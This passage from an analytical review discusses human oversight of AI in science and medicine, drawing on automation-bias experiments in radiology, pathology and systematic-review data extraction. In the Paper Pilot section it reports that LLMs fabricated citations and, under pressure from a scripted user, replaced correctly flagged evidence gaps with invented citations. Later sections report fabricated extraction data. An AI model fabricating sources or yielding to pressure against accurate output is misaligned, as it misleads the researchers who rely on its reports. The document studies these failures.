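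In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than researchers at the core tasks of science, and still argue that people should lead research. Their case and some points about how errors behave provide four replies to this argument, some stronger than others.

The first reply is that errors often come in groups. Suppose the extraction tool mistakes standard errors for standard deviations in every report from one journal, and ten of those reports are in the meta-analysis. All ten trials then get far too much weight when the researcher pools them, whereas errors in random directions would partly cancel out. Under the formula, a reviewer who catches half of the errors makes five corrections. But if she has an even chance of noticing the mistake each time, the chance that she misses all ten is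 about one in a thousand, and once she has noticed it she can look for the rest. This makes review more valuable than the break-even point suggests, but only if she knows what a standard error is, because otherwise she will miss all ten.

Heidari and Mohseni also argue that a system that is more accurate than people today may not stay accurate in a new domain, and that somebody has to be able to check this without relying entirely on the system. This is a good reason to keep people who can do so, but a weaker reason to let them change individual results, since a laboratory could test the tool regularly on trials with known answers and otherwise leave its outputs alone.

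The second reply concerns decisions that have no correct answer. Whether a meta-analysis should cover everyone randomised or only those who finished treatment depends on the question the researcher wants to answer. Whether a funder should put pain relief ahead of longer survival depends on what people value. Heidari and Mohseni use an analogy to argue that knowing what people value would not entitle an AI system to decide for them. Even if a system could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The argument is strong for research priorities but weak for the hundreds of small choices inside a study, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine ones.

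The third reply is about accountability. AI systems do not answer to professional norms, and a scientific community can't sanction them as it can a member. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want a named person to answer for each research question and conclusion, and to have real authority to reject what the AI system proposes. But the need for accountability doesn't by itself show that this person should overrule the system case by case, because she could answer for having chosen a well-tested tool, much as a doctor answers for trusting a laboratory's blood test.

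### Understanding as an aim of science

The remaining reply is Heidari and Mohseni's main argument. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. People would and should use those answers, but nobody could say why a vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle were withdrawn. They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is for a human community to share understanding and pass it on to new members. This understanding includes being able to explain claims, challenge and reject them, and keep doing the work without depending on one AI system.

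Heidari and Mohseni defend this aim by arguing that understanding is valuable in itself, that it lets people notice and correct failures, and that a society that doesn't understand what it is doing cannot really govern itself. The second argument is probably the most persuasive to someone who cares mainly about patients, but they concede that it would lose force if people could independently confirm that AI systems were reliable and pursued human ends. How persuasive the other two are depends instead on how much speed a reader would give up for understanding.

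Heidari and Mohseni distinguish reliance on AI from scientists' existing reliance on things they don't understand, such as statistical software whose calculations few researchers could do by hand. They argue that when people gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people whom anyone could question, such as the specialists who wrote the software. An AI system can take over a task without any person having the understanding it replaces.

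From this aim they derive a test with two parts for delegating a research task to AI:

- **Human understanding:** the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
- **Human direction:** accountable people must keep the judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends.

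The test allows researchers to delegate a lot of some tasks. They may let AI check that their results reproduce, if they understand the work being checked. In a systematic review of a well-structured literature, Heidari and Mohseni would let AI find and screen the papers, because the understanding lies mainly in the synthesis. Researchers should keep the final judgement on what results mean, and preferably form their own interpretation before asking for the AI's.

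Retrieval can be hard to separate from synthesis in data extraction. Copying a number from a table seems close to retrieval, but choosing between the table of all 200 patients and the table of those who finished treatment is part of the synthesis. A research group that delegated "extraction" as a single task would delegate both the copying and the choice of table.

Heidari and Mohseni also recognise that nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI system. They suggest testing understanding where institutions already do, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. An examiner who asked the two pathologists to explain their scores would probably find out which one had studied the slide.

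Heidari reports writing the paper's thesis and first draft without AI, but the wording of the two-part test came from suggestions by Claude, Anthropic's AI system, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. By the paper's own standards, this is acceptable if both authors can defend the test themselves.

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones for cases where findings arrive faster than people can absorb them. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that software can check. A checked proof establishes that a result follows, even if no mathematician can explain why. Similarly, doctors gave general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Under their proposal, doctors could use an AI-discovered drug that had succeeded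 in clinical trials, while papers would label the finding as not yet understood and researchers would prioritise explaining it.

This largely answers the worry about delayed cures. There is also an urgent-need track, which lets researchers skip the work of understanding during the research itself. It requires exceptional stakes, a democratic decision by the people affected or their representatives, disclosure, and priority for later explanation. It is hard to see how anyone could organise such a decision during an epidemic. Some cost remains in any case, because money spent explaining a drug that already works is not available for finding the next one.

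### Standing behind a single claim

A scientific community can understand a method even when a particular paper's author does not. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) sets a standard for the individual called authorial warrant, which is a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim within their contribution. A statistician needs it for a paper's statistical claims but not for the pathology.

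Mirończuk contrasts warrant with disclosure, which records that someone used a model but not whether they can defend the result. Disclosure is also rare. He cites a study in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, but only about 0.1% of the full-text papers examined since 2023 disclosed any AI use, although the share was rising.

Mirończuk calls it cognitive delegation when a researcher uses a model's output as a basis for choosing a hypothesis, method, source or interpretation. This threatens warrant, while routine delegation, such as formatting, doesn't ordinarily affect judgement. The same tool can be used for either. For example, asking a model for candidate references is routine delegation if the researcher assesses each one and also runs a proper search, but it becomes cognitive delegation if she treats the model's list as the relevant literature.

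Researchers may delegate cognitive work to a model if they evaluate the output in a way that suits the task. They should test code and compare its results with reference data, and consider alternatives to an interpretation. As a practical test, they should be able to reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. The researcher who accepted −6.2 would fail this test because they could not explain why 19 patients were missing from each group.

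Mirończuk does not require authors to be able to produce the delegated result from scratch. On this point his standard is looser than that of Heidari and Mohseni, who want the community to retain the skills. A field could meet his standard but not theirs if every author had warrant for their claims but nobody in the field could still do an extraction unaided.

People may also be wrong about their own understanding. Mirończuk draws on Messeri and Crockett's 2024 account of "illusions of understanding", in which researchers who use AI believe they understand more than they do and find it harder to notice that their methods and questions are narrowing. A fluent explanation from an AI system could easily have this effect, because following an explanation feels much like being able to give one. An author can therefore sincerely declare that she has warrant when she does not. Mirończuk suggests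 live questioning without a model as one way to check, but nobody has yet tested whether his proposals cultivate or measure warrant. Even real warrant does not guarantee accuracy, since people can give good reasons for a wrong answer.

### Reserving decisions for the author

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) is a set of instructions and procedures for drafting a scientific paper with an LLM. It is meant to build human authority into the writing process, and it reserves four kinds of decision for the human author: whether the science is valid, the methods are adequate, the evidence is sufficient, and the paper should be released. Other LLMs may review the draft, but only as advisers.

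The author exercises this authority at eight approval points, from the scope of the paper to its final release. The procedure labels each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information, and a claim cannot pass the claim-approval point without a link to its evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the approval points give the author formal authority. The links may do more to give the author real authority, because they make it easier to become informed. Even so, an author with 150 claims to approve the night before a deadline will probably approve most of them without checking the evidence.

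Jha and colleagues tested some of the drafting rules on two older OpenAI models. They asked each model for a literature review on six subtopics, two of which the supplied papers did not cover. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations. GPT-4o-mini fabricated none, but it covered all the unsupported subtopics in confident prose without citations. With the rules, neither model fabricated a citation, and the two models flagged 88 of the 90 unsupported subtopics as gaps.

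In a further test, a scripted user claimed that the editor would not accept gaps and told the models to replace each one with a real citation. GPT-4o-mini gave way on 26 of 36 subtopics and GPT-5.2 on 2 of 24. The models had been right to leave the gaps, so the instruction from the person in charge turned right outputs into wrong ones. The formula represents this effect as f, and no reserved decision would have prevented it. These tests measured how models draft under the rules. No human authors made the four reserved decisions, so the tests don't show how many errors an author would catch.

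### What theory leaves open

None of this work gives values for c and f. They presumably vary with the task, the time available, the reviewer's skill and whether she forms a view first. Measuring them requires studies of people reviewing outputs with known errors.

A study of human review has to report both the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct and the share of its right answers that they spoil. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time and the error rate after review is about 3%. The reviewer may have corrected half of the errors and spoiled 2% of the right answers, or she may have corrected nothing and spoiled 1%. In the first case, she needs a rule that stops her from making unnecessary changes. In the second, she can't correct the system's errors. An unchanged average is just as ambiguous. The pathologists who reviewed AIM-NASH's scores may have changed almost nothing,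 or they may have done about as much harm as good.

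## Experiments: what people do when the AI is wrong

Most experiments in which people review outputs with known errors come from radiology. Researchers show a doctor an image with a suggestion, make some of the suggestions wrong, and count how often the doctor is wrong too. More recent experiments do much the same with LLMs and written cases.

### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and placed them on the BI-RADS scale, whose categories run from a normal breast to a finding that is very probably cancer. Every mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had in fact chosen the categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.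 Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right category, suggestion right | Right category, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which in a clinic could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

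The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not measure the radiologists' accuracy without AI suggestions. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers therefore combines the gain from correct suggestions with the loss from incorrect ones. For example, if these readers would have got 60% right alone (an invented figure), correct suggestions raised their score by 20 points and incorrect ones lowered it by 40.

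People also follow wrong advice from other people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, and each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

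Labeling the advice as coming from an AI system had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI system, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much. A researcher who says she distrusts AI outputs may therefore still accept them.

In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 28% resisted it both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% resisted both times. Two cases per person are too few to show that some people are gullible and others immune. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would resist both and a quarter neither, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted who would be misled, so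 a laboratory probably can't solve the problem by picking the right kind of person as its reviewer.

### Errors that people share with the system

A doctor who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it. To determine whether the output caused the mistake, researchers need the doctor's unaided answer to the same case.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's error, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. Only the other 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, so the 93 matches overstate automation bias.

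Only 120 of the 5,264 observations gave the pathologists a wrong output to follow, and without the model they could have been right on at most 39 of those. The 12 changes therefore mean that the model's errors led the pathologists to a wrong diagnosis in at least three in ten of the cases on those slides that they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

People also misread most of the slides that the model got wrong (the 81 shared errors), so even a pathologist who ignored the model completely would have caught no more than a third of its mistakes. The hypothetical calculation for double data extraction would be far too optimistic for a task like this one, because it assumed that the tool and the researcher, each wrong on 5% of values, made their errors independently.

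Wrong AI outputs can cause errors that people would not make on their own. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong ones pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

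### Missing what the system did not flag

When the system overlooks a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again, whereas a wrong suggestion at least gives the reader something to examine.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they assessed the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas and scores each one. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

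For the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, their eyes settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. A change that small seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

On the 14 healthy cases with false marks, by contrast, readers did better with AI. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when reading it without AI, but only two did so when the product had put three marks on it. The marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

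Part of both results may have another explanation. Every reader did the round without AI first, so anything that made readers generally less inclined to call a case suspicious in the second round would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, whether or not the AI caused it.

The researchers want vendors to set their products to miss fewer cancers, since readers can often dismiss a false mark. But products set this way will usually mark more areas, which the researchers also warn against. The median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

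Readers can do better overall with AI even if they find far fewer of the cancers it misses. Readers in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* assessed 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate on average with AI than without. Screening with AI support also found more cancers in MASAI, a large Swedish trial. Suppose an AI system flags 90 of 100 cancers. If Taib and colleagues' figures held for the other ten, readers would find about seven of them alone and four with AI. If the flags raised detection among the 90 from 80% to 88%, readers would find about seven more there, for a net gain of four. But they would be a much worse safeguard, because they would catch fewer of the cancers the system misses.

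### Rejecting a right answer

People also override correct outputs. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists chose a different category in 18% to 20% of the cases where the suggestion was correct. Applied to the 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions, the published percentages imply that very experienced radiologists corrected about 5.5 of the incorrect ones and replaced about 5 of the correct ones with wrong answers. They would have been right on 71% of the mammograms, compared with 70% if they had accepted every suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists would have been right on 62%. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories involves judgement, so some of the departures may have been defensible.

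In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then gave a final answer with an LLM's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the LLM was right, the physician failed to adopt the right answer 35.7% of the time. When the physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time.

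Because the two failure rates are almost equal, a general warning to trust the LLM less would probably reduce one and increase the other. The physicians needed a way to tell which of its answers to trust. The second failure, in which a physician replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, is also easy to mistake for good oversight, because a log of how often people overrule an AI system will count it as independent judgement.

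### Doctors with language models

Language models give people a conclusion with reasons for it, while image-reading systems typically give a mark or a category. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. A randomly chosen half had GPT-4, a 2023 model, in addition to the usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the model scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

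Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the interval rules out a large benefit from access to GPT-4 but not a modest one.

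The model could evidently provide useful information, but the physicians using it did not give better answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, become attached to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test these explanations. The comparison with the model alone was a secondary analysis.

Access to the same model did help with a different task, deciding how to treat and manage patients. The 92 physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* worked on five such cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes to each case. The extra time may have contributed to the better answers. The difference between the two trials could also come from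 the cases or the scoring.

Unlike these two trials, another trial planted errors in some of GPT-4's answers. Physicians reasoned less accurately when given the answers with errors, even though they had completed 20 hours of training on AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that used spoken consultations instead of written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 consultations with a patient simulated by GPT-4o. A diagnostic tool built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and suggested possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could see these suggestions in a randomly selected set of consultations, and the suggestions were hidden in the rest. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and independent doctors judged the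 diagnoses without knowing whether the tool had been visible.

After statistical adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The doctors could not consult any other reference in either case, so the comparison probably overstates the tool's benefit. At least one author lists the company that makes the tool as an affiliation.

Hiding the tool's suggestions in some consultations gave the study a baseline that many studies of automation bias lack. When doctors could see the tool's leading suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%), so most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (interval −3 to 37), and the study was too small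 to show whether the visible errors misled anyone.

The published counts suggest that doctors reached the right first diagnosis in about 6 of the 51 consultations in which they saw a wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of the 47 in which the wrong suggestion was hidden. This estimate assumes that the doctor and the tool were always counted as agreeing when both were right. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not plan this comparison.

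Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the tool helped most with difficult cases, adding 44 points in the hardest quarter and subtracting 8 in the easiest. But they defined difficulty by how often unaided doctors had failed in the same experiment. With an average of three unaided consultations per case, some cases will have looked hard or easy by chance, which would exaggerate this pattern.

### When training protects people

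In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect of training than Dratsch and colleagues had. Dusunceli Atman's team gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, which GPT-4 Turbo had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each case described the patient and the imaging findings and gave an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, with a sentence of interpretation. The estimate fitted the case in half of the readings and differed from the fitting estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points in the rest.

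The ten residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was accurate and 45.3% when it was misleading. In malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The other ten residents, who were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology, were right in 90.7% of cases with an accurate estimate and 89.3% with a misleading one.

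Very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did far worse than these residents when the AI's suggestion was wrong. How the cases were presented may explain much of the difference. The residents read a description in standard vocabulary, which someone who knows what the terms imply can compare directly with the percentage. A radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to see the finding and decide how to describe it. This makes the AI's suggestion harder to check, and Liu and colleagues report from earlier work that people defer to AI more as its outputs become harder to verify.

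Knowledge of breast imaging protected the older residents, who had not been taught to distrust AI. Still, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did not randomise anyone to training, so they cannot separate the effect of the rotation from that of the extra years. The younger residents also had weaknesses that AI did not cause, since they put only 44% of malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group even when the AI's estimate fit the case.

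The LLMs in these experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) date from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind the leading models of October 2026. A newer model would presumably give wrong suggestions less often than Cusacovich and colleagues' tool, whose leading suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations. The gap that Goh and colleagues found between the model and its users may well be larger now. How people respond to a wrong answer depends less on the model's age, though a better model's errors could be harder to recognise.

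### Do the proposed remedies change decisions?

The most obvious remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the AI output. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, whereas advice that appears automatically may prime them to search for evidence that confirms it. They suggest giving AI advice only on request but did not test this.

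*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians received the AI system's opinion first and others received it as a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI system did not automatically outperform the system alone. Physicians can therefore benefit from an AI opinion even when it comes first, but better average scores don't show which order would lead them to catch more of the system's errors.

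*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* suggests that judging first offers limited protection against AI errors. The physicians in the study had already answered each question unaided, yet they gave up about a third of their right answers when the LLM disagreed. They could see the disagreement because they had recorded a view first, but they still had to work out who was right. The researcher in the blood-pressure example had a better chance of doing so, because she could return to the trial report and see where −6.2 came from.

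Asking people to write down a reason before they accept or reject an output might make them look for evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision model in which trainees must state their own diagnostic reasoning before they review the AI's. Sánchez recommends listing possible diagnoses first and explicitly verifying any disagreement, but adds that nobody has evaluated how these proposals affect diagnostic performance. A reviewer asked for a written reason could also copy the AI's own explanation.

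There is somewhat more evidence for displaying the AI's uncertainty, but all of it is indirect. In a report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposes showing the probability of each output. Participants in Gaube and colleagues' experiment felt less confident when they gave a wrong diagnosis, so a signal that the system was unsure might have reached people who already had doubts. But a number can also mislead. The younger residents in the breast-imaging study followed risk estimates given as percentages. A displayed score also cannot help with a cancer that the system has not marked, because there is no mark to attach it to.

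Explanations change decisions, though not always for the better. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when advice labelled as coming from an AI system included marks on the image, and those without specialist training gained most. However, all of the advice in that experiment was right, so anything that made it more persuasive would have raised accuracy. According to *AI Consilium*, a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

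An LLM's citations seem to work mainly by persuading. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who had been wrong adopted the LLM's right answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. But physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one. The researchers did not add citations at random, so the questions with and without them may have differed in other ways. Even so, such large differences for both right and wrong answers suggest that many physicians treated the presence of a source as a reason to agree.

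A citation could help more if people opened it and checked whether it supported the claim. Checking takes time, and in the blood-pressure example the highlighted table row did contain the cited number, but it was the wrong number.

### What planted errors can show about research

The experiments differ widely in how often the AI output was wrong and in whether anyone measured the same task without AI.

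| Experiment | Share of outputs wrong | Where the errors came from | Comparison without visible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Planted | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | Planted | No |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | A real product's errors, deliberately over-represented | Yes, always first |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 50% | Planted | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 38% | The tool's own errors on hard cases | Yes |
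| Lung pathology trial | 2.3% | The model's own errors | Yes |

Researchers raise the AI's error rate so that participants see enough errors in a manageable number of cases. If a system were wrong in 2% of cases, a radiologist would have to read 600 mammograms to see 12 errors. Experiments with high error rates show that people can be misled, and under what conditions, but not how many wrong results will get through in ordinary work.

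These experiments could understate or overstate how readily people follow a wrong output. A reader who meets an error in every third case may become suspicious and check more carefully than she would with a system that is nearly always right, which would lead to an understatement. The experiments could overstate the problem because a participant in an online study has less reason to take care than a doctor with a patient or a scientist with her name on a paper. Researchers also tend to choose convincing errors and difficult cases, while a real system may make some errors that anyone would spot.

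The finding that probably applies best to research is that people do worse on items a system has missed. It comes from experienced readers using a commercial product, and an AI system's list of papers or eligible patients likewise gives no sign of what is missing. The experiments are a weaker guide to data extraction, where a researcher can reopen the trial report. They provide almost no evidence about how people respond when an AI system proposes a question or a method, because every case in the experiments had a known right answer.

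A research group can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in a tool's output before they check it. If they catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would distinguish a reviewer who catches half of the errors from one who catches a tenth. The group would also need to count the correct values that reviewers changed. It would need to delete some outcomes the tool had found as well, because a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong numbers may not notice missing ones.

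## Comparisons inside research tasks: literature reviews, data extraction and trial recruitment

A systematic review answers a question using every study that meets criteria set in advance. People who write these reviews counted one another's mistakes long before LLMs, and some now count the mistakes of AI tools in the same way. Because systematic reviewing is itself research, these findings apply to research directly, while those from the experiments with radiologists apply by analogy with clinical work.

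### Checking a colleague's numbers or extracting them again

In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues compared two ways for a pair of people to extract data from trial reports. In one, the first person extracted the data and the second checked them. In the other, both extracted the data independently and then settled their differences. A different pair used each method on the same 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders, with the same form.

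The checker reviewed a colleague's values, while the independent extractor had to settle on her own values first, which is much closer to deciding. Nobody used AI, so the experiment tests the order of work without interference from people's feelings about machines.

In the results, published in 2006, extraction followed by a check produced 21.7% more errors than independent extraction. This is a relative increase, so if independent extraction got 15 values in 100 wrong, extraction with a check would get about 18 wrong. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, add that the difference came mainly from inaccurate values, with no clear difference in omissions. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time. The errors also did little damage, as neither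 method's pooled result differed significantly from the one based on the reference data in any of the six meta-analyses.

This was a pilot study with four people, and a larger trial found a smaller difference. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues had 26 pairs extract data from six studies each. Every pair used three methods: independent extraction, ordinary checking, and checking with software that links each value to its place in the paper. Errors affected 17%, 17% and 18% of items respectively. Checking took about 90 minutes per study with or without the software, while independent extraction took 142 minutes.

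In the trial's final analysis, the odds of an error were about 12% higher with the software than with independent extraction. The links took checkers straight to the source of each value and had the same drawback as the highlighted table row in the blood-pressure example.

*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) collects error rates from several such studies. They range from 34% to 36% when one person extracts alone, from 16% to 24% when a second person checks, and from 14% to 16% when two people work independently. Most of the gain apparently comes from adding a second person. Having the two work independently seems to add a smaller gain, and the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from Cochrane's firm rule on outcome data.

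Experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions, but it may matter less in data extraction. Mathes and colleagues summarise a study by Horton and colleagues in which 24% to 28% of extracted items were wrong, regardless of how much extraction people had done before. They also describe a statistician's check of reviews from one Cochrane group. Half of the reviews contained errors, and about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing a standard error with a standard deviation, as in the blood-pressure example. Every error changed a pooled result, although the statistician's team judged that none changed a review's conclusions.

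### When an LLM extracts first

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing systematic reviews. Each of the 63 studies went through both the usual human-only process and one in which Claude extracted the data and a person then checked them. The comparison covered 9,341 items. Where the two processes disagreed, adjudicators checked the publication without knowing which process had produced which result. The error types and times come from Gartlehner's presentation of the same study.

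| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data assigned to the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted process was at least as accurate and took a third less time, although it took longer in one of the six reviews, on nerve blocks (85 minutes against 60). Fabricated data were the only kind of error more common with Claude. In each case, the person assigned to check the value against the paper had missed the error.

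The checkers saw Claude's values before forming any of their own. The 9.0% is the error rate of Claude and the checker together, so it doesn't measure how much the checkers contributed. A laboratory deciding whether to drop or improve the check would also need to know Claude's error rate before checking.

Missed data made up well over half of the errors. Claude was instructed to enter "not reported" when it couldn't find an item. A checker can confirm a number by looking at one table row, but confirming that a number is absent requires searching the whole paper and perhaps its supplement. The "not reported" entries therefore take the longest to check and are also the most likely to be wrong.

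The design also misses errors that Claude and the human team shared, because the adjudicators investigated only disagreements. If both took a standard error for a standard deviation, their matching values counted as correct. The two processes agreed on 77.2% of items, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists working without the model also made most of the errors it made. If Claude and the human team shared errors in the same way when reading badly written trial reports, both columns of the table overstate accuracy.

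Newer studies also mostly report time savings. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, ChatGPT extraction with human review took under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised crossover trial in which five experienced reviewers summarised and assessed papers on mpox. For some papers, they first received a summary by OpenAI's o3 model. They were 7.9 minutes faster with the summary, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.5 to 17.3) includes zero.

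Accuracy in that trial was 100% with and without the LLM. This is reassuring about the tool, but it also means the trial can't show whether people would have caught a mistake. The trial included only 20 tasks and six papers, and the items were fairly general, such as the theme, time and place of each study. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, which would typically leave out much of the results.

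AI tools make more errors when extracting harder items. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a case study on infusion pumps, found high agreement between AI and manual extraction on structured items and less on items that needed interpretation. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a review of studies published since January 2025, reported accuracy as low as 37% on some regulatory and clinical-trial tasks. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) tested several LLMs on extracting data for meta-analysis. The data the models extracted was usually right, but they consistently left out important information.

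### The LLM as second extractor

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues compared data extracted by Elicit and ChatGPT with data extracted by two people. Precision (the share of extracted items that were right) and recall (the share of available items that the tool found) were between 88.8% and 92.2%, and 4% of the data were confabulated. They propose that one person and one AI tool each extract the data and that a second person compares the results.

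This keeps the useful part of double extraction, because a value the model made up will usually differ from the one a person found. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 5.2% of the data the model extracted were wrong. A person comparing those data with her own extraction would see a disagreement wherever she had not made the same mistake.

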